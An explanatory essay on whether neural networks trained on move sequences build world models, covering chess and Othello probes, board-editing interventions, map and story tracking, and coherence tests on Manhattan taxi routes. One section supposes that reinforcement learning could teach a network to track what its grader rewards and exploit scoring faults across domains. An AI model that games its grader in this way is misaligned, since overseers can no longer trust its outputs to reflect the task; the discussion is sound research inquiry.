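# Do neural networks learn world models that carry over to new domains, and would reward-seeking carry over with them?

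## What is the dispute about world models, and why does reward enter it?

In AI research, a world model is a system's internal representation of the states of some domain and how they change, which the system uses to produce its outputs. In 1943, before AI was a field, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. Early AI researchers wrote such models by hand. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, used one to answer questions about blocks on a tabletop. Hand-written models worked poorly in messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, remarking that "the world is its own best model".

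Neural networks trained to predict text can now hold conversations, write programs and play board games, and researchers disagree about what these networks learn. Some think that such a network learns a model of whatever produced its data, without anyone programming one. Others think that it learns statistical patterns of wording, or many local heuristics, which are rules that each work in one setting. Chess is a good test case because, as *Chess-World-Model* (2026) notes, a sequence of moves determines the exact position on the board. Researchers can therefore train a network on written moves alone and compare what it has learned with the true position.

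### How the networks learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights. Millière and Buckner's survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) describes it as layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result on. Training measures the network's error on an example, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this millions or billions of times.

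A language model is a network trained on next-token prediction. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a probability for each possible next token given the ones before it:

P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1})

When a network is trained on chess games instead of prose, the tokens spell out moves. After "e4 e5 Nf3", a well-trained network gives a high probability to "Nc6", a common reply, and almost none to a move that no piece could make. Its training data contain no picture of the board and no list of rules.

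Companies that build chatbots then add a stage called post-training, which adjusts the network using example conversations and people's rankings of its responses. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a network's behaviour more likely when a high score follows it. The score is the reward, and the program, model or person that assigns it is the grader. For example, a chess network might play whole games while a program assigns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The training algorithm searches for weights that maximise the expected reward, E[R(y)], over the outputs y that the network produces. Next-token prediction trains the network to predict the moves that people made, whereas RL trains it to make whatever moves the grader scores highly. A few lines of code can grade a chess game, while the grader for an essay may be a person or a second network trained on people's rankings.

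### The stochastic-parrot argument

The best-known sceptical argument comes from computational linguistics, in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. Because a text corpus contains only expressions, they conclude that a system trained on text alone has no way to learn M, however much text it gets.

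Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus is very good at statistics, but it knows no English and cannot see the islands. It taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, and one day cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can still reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to answer similarly worded messages that way, and A reads meaning into the reply. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can no longer pass as B, because it has never connected the words "stick" or "bear" with any object. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which produced "You're not going to get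 away with this!"

A less famous thought experiment in the same paper is closer to chess. A model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no record of what any program does when it runs, and is then asked to execute a program. Bender and Koller agree that the test is unfair. Their point is that the training data lack the information needed to pass it. They concede that real code collections include unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. A learner equipped to recognise those tests would have partial grounding, meaning a link between symbols and what they are about.

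Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the argument its name a year later in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Most of the paper is about harms: prejudice absorbed from web text, financial costs, environmental damage, and readers who mistake fluent output for the words of someone accountable. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". It also denies that generated text is grounded in "any model of the world". This denial goes beyond what follows from Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, because a network could in principle track a chessboard perfectly without any communicative intent.

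People often use "stochastic parrot" more crudely, to mean that a language model recites its training data. Bender rejects this reading. In an interview published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), she explains that "stochastic" means randomised according to a probability distribution, so the output is not verbatim, and that "parrot" comes from the verb, meaning to repeat without understanding. The claim that models just recite their training data is also false. Models memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that their capacity to memorise is limited and that they produce text that does not appear in their training data.

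A more careful sceptic accepts the novelty but argues that networks interpolate, so they succeed on cases close to their training examples and fail out of distribution, on data or tasks unlike those they were trained on. Such a chess network would play sensibly in familiar openings and propose illegal moves in a position that no normal game reaches. Experiments can test this. However, much of the behavioural evidence that Millière and Buckner cite for such brittleness dates from 2023 and 2024, and newer models have far surpassed the ones tested.

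The argument from form is harder to test by performance, because its defenders can deny that good performance requires understanding. Bender and Koller considered what would follow if networks trained on unpaired text in two languages came to translate as well as networks trained on matched translations. They wrote that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that one could instead infer that accurate translation does not require understanding. The argument applies only to systems trained solely on form, whereas current chatbots also learn from people's judgements of their outputs. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing except predict tokens. This inference mistakes a system's training objective for a full description of what the system does.

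A learner that sees only written chess moves could not work out what a wooden bishop looks like, but it could work out where each bishop stands, because the position follows from the moves. Knowing the position would also help it predict the next move. According to *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), good prediction requires keeping track of the board, generating moves according to the rules, and knowing enough strategy to guess which legal move the player chose. The argument leaves open whether a trained network meets those demands by tracking the board or by some simpler method, so this has to be tested by experiment.

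### Three claims about a chess network

Millière and Buckner's minimal definition of a world model is a "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representation" of the things, relations or processes in a system's environment. "Structure-preserving" means that relations among the network's internal states mirror relations in the domain. "Behaviorally efficacious" means that the network's success depends on this mirroring. The definition therefore covers representation and use, but not transfer to new domains, which public argument tends to add.

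The representation claim, for chess, is that activity inside the network carries information about where the pieces stand. Researchers test it with a probe, a small predictor trained to read a given fact from that activity. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used one probe for each of the 64 squares. Each probe sorts its square into one of 13 states: empty, or holding one of the six kinds of piece in either colour. The probe for square i at layer l is

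P_{i,l} = softmax(A_l · W_{i,l})

where A_l is the network's activity at that layer, W_{i,l} holds the probe's own weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The probe is deliberately weak. The position is not a linear function of the list of moves, so a linear probe that reads it accurately shows that the network has already done the work of computing it.

The use claim is that the network's choice of move depends on this information. A network might represent the board accurately without using that representation to produce its output. Researchers test for use with an intervention, a deliberate change to the network's internal activity. For example, they might alter the activity so that the probe reads an empty square where a bishop stood, then check whether the network stops proposing moves for that bishop. Errors provide a further check, which Millière and Buckner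 explain using singular and plural verbs but which works equally well for chess. When the network proposes an illegal move, researchers can check whether the probe reads a mistaken position in which the move would be legal. If it does, and correcting the activity also corrects the move, there is reason to think that the network had misrepresented the board. Millière and Buckner add that such tests cannot by themselves establish what an internal state is supposed to represent. That requires a theory of the state's function, usually one based on what training selected it to do.

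The transfer claim is that what the network has learned works in other domains. A domain is a family of tasks with its own objects and vocabulary, such as chess, coding or planetary orbits. The network might carry over an invariant relationship, one that stays the same when the objects, wording or surroundings change. In a chess fork, for example, a knight attacks the king and the queen at once, and the opponent has time to save only one of them. A player of noughts and crosses whose single mark creates two threats to complete a line wins for the same reason, since the opponent can block only one. A network could use what it had learned about the fork in both games if it had learned it as a relation between threats and replies, but not if it had learned it as an arrangement of knights and queens. Competent play from strange chess positions would be evidence of generalisation within chess,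 but not of transfer to other domains.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. A network could compute a complete board, rely on it for every move, and gain nothing from it on any other task. Yet people often move from one claim to another without argument. For example, the AI researcher Andrew Ng drew conclusions about large language models from results on Othello-GPT, a small network trained on moves from one board game, Othello. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) quotes him calling the results, in 2023, a "compelling demonstration" that large language models build world models. Ng also said he was comfortable concluding that such models understand the world to some extent.

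As of 2026, Millière and Buckner regard board-game networks as the strongest evidence that language models could meet the minimal definition. They say it is controversial whether large models trained on ordinary text exploit similar correspondences with the real world. They also describe two stricter standards. One requires the world model to be globally coherent, respecting all the constraints of its domain at once, and they report doubts that even Othello-GPT meets it. The other requires the network to run its world model forward in order to plan. They know of no evidence that Othello-GPT does this, although they cite a chess-trained network that looks several moves ahead. Researchers who accept the same experiments can therefore disagree over whether a network has a world model because they apply different standards.

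### Does a world model amount to understanding?

Gupta and Pruthi argue that even if researchers found a complete board inside a chess network and showed that every move depended on it, this would still fall short of understanding as people have it. One of their examples is a computer that Douglas Hofstadter imagined, built from dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To find out whether 641 is prime, someone lines up 641 dominoes in the input stretch and tips the first. The falling chains test possible divisors one after another, and a particular stretch falls only if one of them divides 641. With a model that tracks every domino, we could explain that a domino in that stretch never falls because its neighbour never fell, nor did the neighbour's neighbour, and so on back through the machine. But the explanation a person wants is that 641 is prime, and a list of standing and fallen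 dominoes doesn't include that fact.

Gupta and Pruthi make the same point with other examples. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who check every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Many mathematicians easily verify Don Zagier's one-sentence proof about sums of two squares but struggle to understand it. Similarly, someone can picture electrons jumping between the fixed orbits of Niels Bohr's atom without grasping that the theory's purpose was to explain why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies. Gupta and Pruthi object to treating a world model as proof that an AI system understands, though they do not claim that AI systems cannot understand.

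One reply is to count "641 is prime" as one of the states that the model tracks. Gupta and Pruthi answer that a framework free to add any abstraction it needs becomes impossible to refute. That seems too strong, because a researcher who names the abstract state in advance can train a probe for it, intervene on it and get a negative result, as with a bishop on a given square. Their cases do show that finding the concrete states leaves the abstract ones untested. This matters for transfer because the abstract states are more likely to carry over. For example, primality also explains the behaviour of an electronic computer running the same test, while the position of the four-hundredth domino explains nothing outside the domino machine.

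### Where reward comes in

Reinforcement learning supplies an abstraction of this kind. A company may train one network on chess, programming, arithmetic and customer letters. The objects and vocabulary change from task to task, but in each of them a grader scores the output and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If networks learn what is common to many domains, they may learn to represent which outputs the grader scores highly. A network that had learned this would play good chess moves because they score well, and would play bad ones if a fault in the scoring program favoured them. Given a task unlike any in its training, it might choose its output according to whatever grader it represented as present. But the network might instead learn chess from the chess tasks and programming from the programming tasks, without representing grading at all. The inference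 from world models to reward-seeking needs several premises beyond the transfer claim, and any of them could be false even if networks do build world models.

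## Do networks trained to predict sequences build a model of what produces them?

World models are easiest to look for in networks whose training data come from a process that researchers understand completely. Much of this research grew out of one such network, trained on the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, searched the network's internal activity for a representation of the board position, then altered the representation they found to see whether the network's moves would change.

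### Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but working out who holds each one takes some calculation because a disc can change colour many times in a game.

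The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and represents each move at each layer as a list of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Li and colleagues didn't give it the rules or the board, and nothing in its input marks C4 and B4 as neighbours. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. On games outside the training set, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Another version, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

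Memorised games cannot explain this accuracy. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues retrained the network on 20 million games that never opened with one of them, C5. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. The network's error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02%.

### How to train a probe

To train their probes, Li and colleagues fed partial games into Othello-GPT and recorded the 512 numbers at one layer after the last move. They labeled each recording with the true state of every square (black, white or empty), which an ordinary program had worked out. They fitted the probes to 80% of these pairs and tested them on the other 20%. Othello-GPT's weights stayed fixed.

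They began with linear probes, like those already described for chess. The best of these misread 20.4% of squares, compared with 47% for guessing "empty" every time. But the same kind of probe misread only 26.7% on a copy of the network with random weights, so training seemed to have added little. Even a random network preserves some information about the moves.

A nonlinear probe did far better. It has an extra layer:

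p(x) = softmax(W₁·ReLU(W₂·x))

where x is the recorded activity, W₁ and W₂ hold the probe's weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This probe's lowest error rate was 1.7% on the trained network and 25.4% on the random one. Training had evidently put something into the network's activity that made the board readable.

However, a network can carry information that it does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these networks only on sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe of one such network's activity could still tell past from present with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a network trained on the same amount of mixed data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from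 the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%, still above chance. A successful probe is therefore evidence that a network represents something, but leaves open whether the network uses it.

### How to edit the board

An intervention tests the use claim. Li and colleagues took a partial game with board B and chose one square to change, for example turning the disc on E6 from white to black. Call the altered board B′. They then ran the probe's training in reverse, holding the probe's weights fixed and adjusting the network's activity until the probe read B′:

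x′ ← x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′, and α sets the size of each step. One edit was not enough, because later layers also draw on activity from earlier moves, which still reflects the original board. In one example, the layer after the edit restored the disc's old colour. They therefore repeated the edit at several successive layers, then ran the rest of the network to get its prediction.

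If B′ has N legal moves, the network's N most probable moves should match them. Li and colleagues counted each illegal move among those N, and each legal move missing from them, as an error. Over 1,000 test cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors with its activity edited and 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, B′ was a board that no legal game could reach, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The second result is especially informative because no game in the training data could have shown the network which moves were legal on those boards.

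They also edited the squares one at a time to see which ones affected a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it was predicting the choices of players who were trying to win.

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) reviews what Andrew Ng and others have concluded from these results. It accepts that Othello-GPT learned a representation of the board that has been shown to play a role in its predictions. It says that broader claims still need an argument, and that calling this representation a world model does not provide one.

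### Why "mine or yours" made the board easier to read

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a linear probe can read the board from Li and colleagues' network when each disc is labelled "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Their probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for a linear probe trained on colours. Li and colleagues had labelled the discs by colour, which is why their linear probes failed and they concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way".

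The relabelling matters because a linear probe cannot work out a disc's colour from a record of whether it belongs to the player about to move. "Mine" means black on Black's turns and white on White's, so the probe would have to reverse the meaning of that record depending on whose turn it is, and a linear probe can only add up weighted evidence. Colours also aren't needed to predict legal moves, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours".

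The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues found a direction in the network's activity for each of "mine", "yours" and "empty", and changed a square by adding the corresponding vector at each layer. The average number of errors was 0.10 after flipping a disc this way, compared with 2.72 with no edit, and 0.02 after removing a disc, compared with 2.73. They also found a direction that marks the discs flipped by the latest move, and subtracting it cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

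A 99% score could still overstate how well the probe reads the board, since many squares are empty or hold a disc that has never changed colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) accounts for this by calculating the score a probe could get by knowing every move but ignoring all the flips. The "mine or yours" probe closed 92% of the gap between that score and a perfect one. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout.

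Othello-GPT's representation of the board only partly explains its moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the full board could first be read from the network with the layer at which the legal moves could. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that simpler rules suffice once few squares are empty. Editing the represented board in late positions still worked, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so the network seems to use the board alongside these shortcuts. Later work suggests that such local rules may account for much more of the network's play.

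### Could the probe be doing the work?

Even high probe accuracy may not show that the network represents the board. If the network's activity contains a record of the moves, a powerful enough probe could learn to compute the board from them itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, raises this possibility about the original nonlinear Othello probes.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn without help. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. No knowledge of grammar can help with these labels, so a probe can score well only by memorising them. They then defined

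selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. Shrinking the nonlinear probe's middle layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real labels.

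*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects that the control task looks nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task gives it the same label every time, which favours pure memorisation. Selectivity is still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, presents it as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context.

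Three Othello results count against the sceptic's view. First, the nonlinear probe failed on the random network, even though that network's activity also carried traces of the moves. Second, a linear probe, which is too simple to work out the board from the moves, recovers the board almost perfectly. Third, the edits are the best evidence, particularly those that produced impossible boards. If the activity recorded only the moves, an edit could at most have changed it into a record of different moves, and no legal sequence of moves leads to those boards.

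In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a control for the same objection in another domain. They trained a network with 350 million parameters on 500,000 short programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Each training example had five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after the program ran, followed by the program. The data did not include the grids between the start and end of each run. By the end of training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

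As the network wrote each program, Jin and Rinard used probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after every command. A linear probe was 63.2% accurate, and the most powerful probe was 82.3% accurate. But the network might have stored only the commands, and the probes might have learned to work out their effects. To test this, Jin and Rinard invented alternative versions of the language, in which the same commands had different effects, and trained new probes to read the robot's state under those versions. If the network had stored only the commands, the new probes would have been just as accurate. They were less accurate, which suggests that the network's activity reflected what the commands do in the original language.

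This experiment resembles Bender and Koller's thought experiment about Java but does not refute their argument, because the grids before and after each program serve the same purpose as the unit tests that Bender and Koller conceded could give a learner partial grounding. The experiment does show that a network can fill in states that its training text leaves out.

### Which features of the prediction task shape the representation?

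A network trained to predict only the next token could in principle discard everything that does not affect that token. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) tests whether small networks do this in a world simple enough to analyse exactly. A walker starts at the centre of a grid and takes 20 steps, each left, right, up or down. In the simplest version, it must finish where it started, and all such routes are equally likely.

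The chance of each step then depends only on where the walker is and how many steps remain. With diagonal coordinates u = x + y and v = x − y, every step changes both u and v by +1 or −1. If τ steps remain, the probability of a step (Δu, Δv) is

P = ¼ · (1 − (u/τ)·Δu) · (1 − (v/τ)·Δv)

Suppose the walker is two squares to the right of the centre after six steps. Then u = v = 2 and τ = 14, so the next step has about a 33% chance of going left, an 18% chance of going right, and a 24% chance each of going up or down. Position and time determine the probabilities of the whole remaining walk. The next-step probabilities contain less information, since they can be the same for walkers in different places.

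The study trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with just one or two layers. They predicted as accurately as is mathematically possible. Just after the first attention step, which combines information from earlier tokens, the network's activity had a simple layout built from three quantities: x/t, y/t and log t, where t is the number of steps taken. Linear probes read these quantities at positions left out of the probes' training with an R² of 0.85 to 0.99 (R² is the share of variation that a prediction explains, so 1 is perfect). The three quantities also predicted the activity itself, with an R² of 0.86 to 0.99, so the activity at that stage contained little besides position and time.

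The study also showed how the networks compute position. Attention takes a plain average of the moves so far, and the networks represent opposite moves by opposite vectors, so a left move cancels a right move. The average is therefore the walker's position divided by the number of steps. Later parts of the network turn this into probabilities for the next step.

Two other versions of the task kept the grid but changed the probabilities, one by having two possible endpoints and the other by having obstacles. Just after attention, well-trained networks for different versions had nearly identical layouts, scoring 0.95 to 0.97 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. Further on, their layouts diverged as each network computed the probabilities for its own version. The obstacles also created three squares from which the walker could only go up or down, with the same probabilities at all three.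 The networks still represented these squares as different places, although predicting the next step didn't require it.

This is evidence that a network can represent more of its world than it needs for the next prediction. How much more it represents, and how neatly, depends partly on the type of network. The study also trained 60 recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a running summary. They predicted equally well, and probes could read the walker's position from them, but it was mixed in with other information. None of the networks were tested on walks unlike those in training, so the study doesn't show how well the representation would work outside its original task.

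### Language models trained on ordinary text

Nobody has a complete set of rules for the millions of subjects covered by a general language model's training text, so researchers test for particular pieces of a world model. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) ran the names of almost 40,000 places through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. With the largest model, the probe reached an R² of 0.91 on places it had not seen. For sites within New York City, many of them obscure, the R² was only 0.36. Similar probes predicted the years in which historical figures died (R² of 0.84) and the release dates of songs, films and books (0.89). Nonlinear probes were hardly any more accurate.

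Here too, the probe might have supplied the structure. If the model recorded only which country each place is in, a probe could learn the countries' locations during training and reproduce the map from those. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes on all but one country and tested them on the omitted country. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to the true location. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised this error from 0.07 to 0.16, where random guessing gives 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own map, and they accept that a hierarchy of regions could produce the same result.

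They also found some evidence that the model uses these coordinates. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they found a single unit whose activity tracked release dates. When they gave the model sentences saying that a famous work "was written in 19" and held the unit at different values, the predicted decade changed. When they switched off a different unit, which tracked location, predictions about local climates worsened the most. They conjecture that such coordinates belong to a fuller causal model of the world, but say they have not shown this.

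Unlike a map of cities, a chessboard changes with every move. The closest equivalent in ordinary prose to tracking a chessboard is keeping track of people and things in a story. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote templates for short stories about tidying a room. In one of them, Sophia puts a key into a basket, where she notices a photo, then moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag. The reader has to say where the key is. Harder stories had more objects, places and moves.

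Forty-eight native English speakers had 40 seconds to read each story. They chose the right one of two answers 79.3% of the time, with accuracy falling from 89% on the easiest stories to 76% on the hardest that they saw. A language model was counted as correct if it gave a higher probability to a continuation with the object in the right place than to one with it in the wrong place. Accuracy in the Pythia family of models rose from 53.5%, close to chance, at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, reaching human level at 410 million. Two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters were almost perfect at every level of difficulty. Text-only models with up to 175 billion parameters had failed earlier tests, which used lists such as "Box 0 contains the painting".

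Drożdż and Heilbron checked whether the models were just guessing that keys tend to be in boxes. They replaced the objects with invented words such as "pothlard", or with unlikely things to put in a drawer, such as a volcano or happiness. Accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. This is good evidence against word association, but a model could still pass the example stories with a simple rule, by naming the last place the object is said to have gone. Drożdż and Heilbron tested only the models' outputs and say they cannot identify the method behind them.

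A world model should also cover what could happen. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Brown University, examined how language models represent events of different plausibility. For example, someone might chill a drink with ice (probable), with snow (improbable), with fire (impossible) or with yesterday (inconceivable). The study took its sentences from *Shades of Zero* (2025), which had found that people give impossible and inconceivable events about the same near-zero likelihood, yet easily tell them apart. A model that tracked only likelihood would therefore miss a distinction that people make.

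Lepori and colleagues used a method even simpler than a linear probe. They took pairs of sentences that differed only in category, recorded the model's activity at the final full stop of each, and averaged the differences:

v = average of (r₊ − r₋)

Here r₊ and r₋ are the activity for the two sentences in a pair. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activity extended further along v. They tested eleven models with up to 13 billion parameters, on new sentences that broke different rules. For example, they applied the direction for impossibility, derived from violations of physics, to violations of biology, such as a person born with wings. Some pairs used the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".

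In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method matched or beat the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* reports that the hardest distinction was between improbable and impossible events, with roughly 85% accuracy. That distinction was also the last to appear, both during training and as models got larger, while the distinction between inconceivable events and everything else appeared first.

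The directions also predicted where people disagree. Of the people surveyed, 53% thought it possible to stay awake for five days, and the directions in one model predicted 67%. For cleaning a cloud, the figures were 5% and 9%. Predictions based on the model's sentence probabilities were much worse, giving 57% for cleaning a cloud. These models seem to represent plausibility separately from how likely a sentence is to appear in text.

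There is less evidence that the models use this representation. Lepori and colleagues report only preliminary success in steering a model's text by adding the directions to its activity. Othello-GPT remains the clearest example of a network that was trained only on prediction and both forms a representation of its domain and uses it. Use is harder to test on ordinary text, because researchers can compare an Othello network's moves with an exact list of legal ones, but there is no such list of sensible ways to continue a story.

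## Is what they learn one coherent model or many local rules?

Probes read facts from a network one at a time, and edits change a few of them, but neither shows whether everything the network has learned about its domain fits together. For example, a network that gives good directions around a city might work out every route from a single street map, or it might use thousands of local heuristics, such as "when heading for the station from this corner, turn east". Either would work for ordinary trips, but only the map would still help a driver who had to leave the usual route.

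### Directions through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on New York taxi routes to find out whether they would learn one coherent model or many local rules. Their method works for any deterministic finite automaton, which is a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as Othello or a street map. A network has recovered such a world if, from every state, it can generate exactly the sequences of moves that the rules allow.

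Researchers often check only whether a network's next move is legal, and this test can be far too easy to pass. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a seven-column version of Connect 4 in which play continues until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that any two different states differ in which sequences of moves they allow. But the shortest sequence that is legal from one state and not the other may be long, so a test of single moves can miss the difference.

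Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. Their compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Their distinction test checks whether, when two routes lead to different states, the network correctly allows some continuations after one route but not the other.

Researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides, found routes between them through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. They then trained transformers to predict the next direction, one on shortest routes and another on random walks through the streets. Both did very well on the usual checks. For new pairs of places, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

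Vafa and colleagues then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination, then let the network continue.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe reads the intersection | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
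| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

When detours replaced one turn in ten, the network trained on shortest routes proposed a nonexistent street at some point on almost every route. Neither the test of whether its turns were legal nor the probe had revealed this weakness.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each network's routes implied. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when it could not fit a route onto the real ones. The map for the random-walk network had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. When the researchers inserted errors into true routes at the same rate as the network made them, the program drew a map much closer to the real Manhattan, so occasional slips by a network with a good map could not explain the false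 streets.

They conclude that incoherent world models make networks fragile, but the random-walk network, which produced that distorted map, still gave valid routes 97% of the time when detours replaced half of its turns. The distinction test predicted robustness better than the map did. The random-walk network had a precision of 0.99 on that test, compared with 0.35 for the shortest-route network. A network can apparently tell places apart well enough to recover from a detour without representing each place in a single consistent way.

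The choice of training routes probably explains much of the difference. Shortest routes never include a wrong turn, so a network trained on them gets no practice at recovering from one. The random-walk network also had about 40 times as much data, which might have helped by itself. But a third network, trained on shortest routes through maps with slightly altered distances, had 14 times as much data as the first and did no better on compression.

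Othello shows the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues tested the two networks from the original Othello-GPT study. The one trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, and played almost perfectly after forced detours. The one trained on championship games did badly on both and failed at the first detour. The best-known evidence for world models comes from the network that passes these stricter tests, but it passes them because its training games covered a wide range of possible positions. Most human records are more like the championship games, which covered a narrower range.

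### How a network learns something new

A world model should also make learning easier. A physicist who knows Newton's laws needs only a few measurements to work out an unfamiliar orbit, because the laws rule out most of the curves that would fit those measurements. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this idea, called an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is the kind of rule a learner tends to settle on when the data allow several. The test examines what the network predicts after a little further training, whereas an ordinary probe reads the network's internal activity.

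The researcher first chooses a candidate world model, which assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. For Othello, x is a list of moves and φ(x) is the resulting board. The researcher then labels each state 0 or 1 by coin toss, trains a fresh copy of the network on a small sample of inputs with their states' labels, and checks how the copy labels inputs it did not see. The researcher repeats this with many sets of labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same board, even though a board missing from the sample has no single correct label.

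Two scores summarise the results. Write m̂_D(x) for the network's prediction on x after training on dataset D, and let 1(y, y′) equal 1 when two predictions match and 0 when they differ. The inductive bias towards respecting state is

R-IB = E[1(m̂_D(X_i), m̂_D(X_j)) | φ(X_i) = φ(X_j)]

and the inductive bias towards distinguishing state is

D-IB = 1 − E[1(m̂_D(X_i), m̂_D(X_j)) | φ(X_i) ≠ φ(X_j)]

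R-IB is the rate at which predictions match for two inputs in the same state, and D-IB is the rate at which they differ for two inputs in different states. For example, suppose that inputs a and b share one state, c and d share another, and the network makes these predictions after training on four datasets:

| Input | State | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
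| a | first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d | second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The predictions for a and b match on three of the four datasets, and those for c and d match on all four. R-IB is therefore (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875. Across the two states, a matches each of c and d on two datasets, and b matches each of them on three. The average match rate is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.75)/4 = 0.625, so D-IB is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375.

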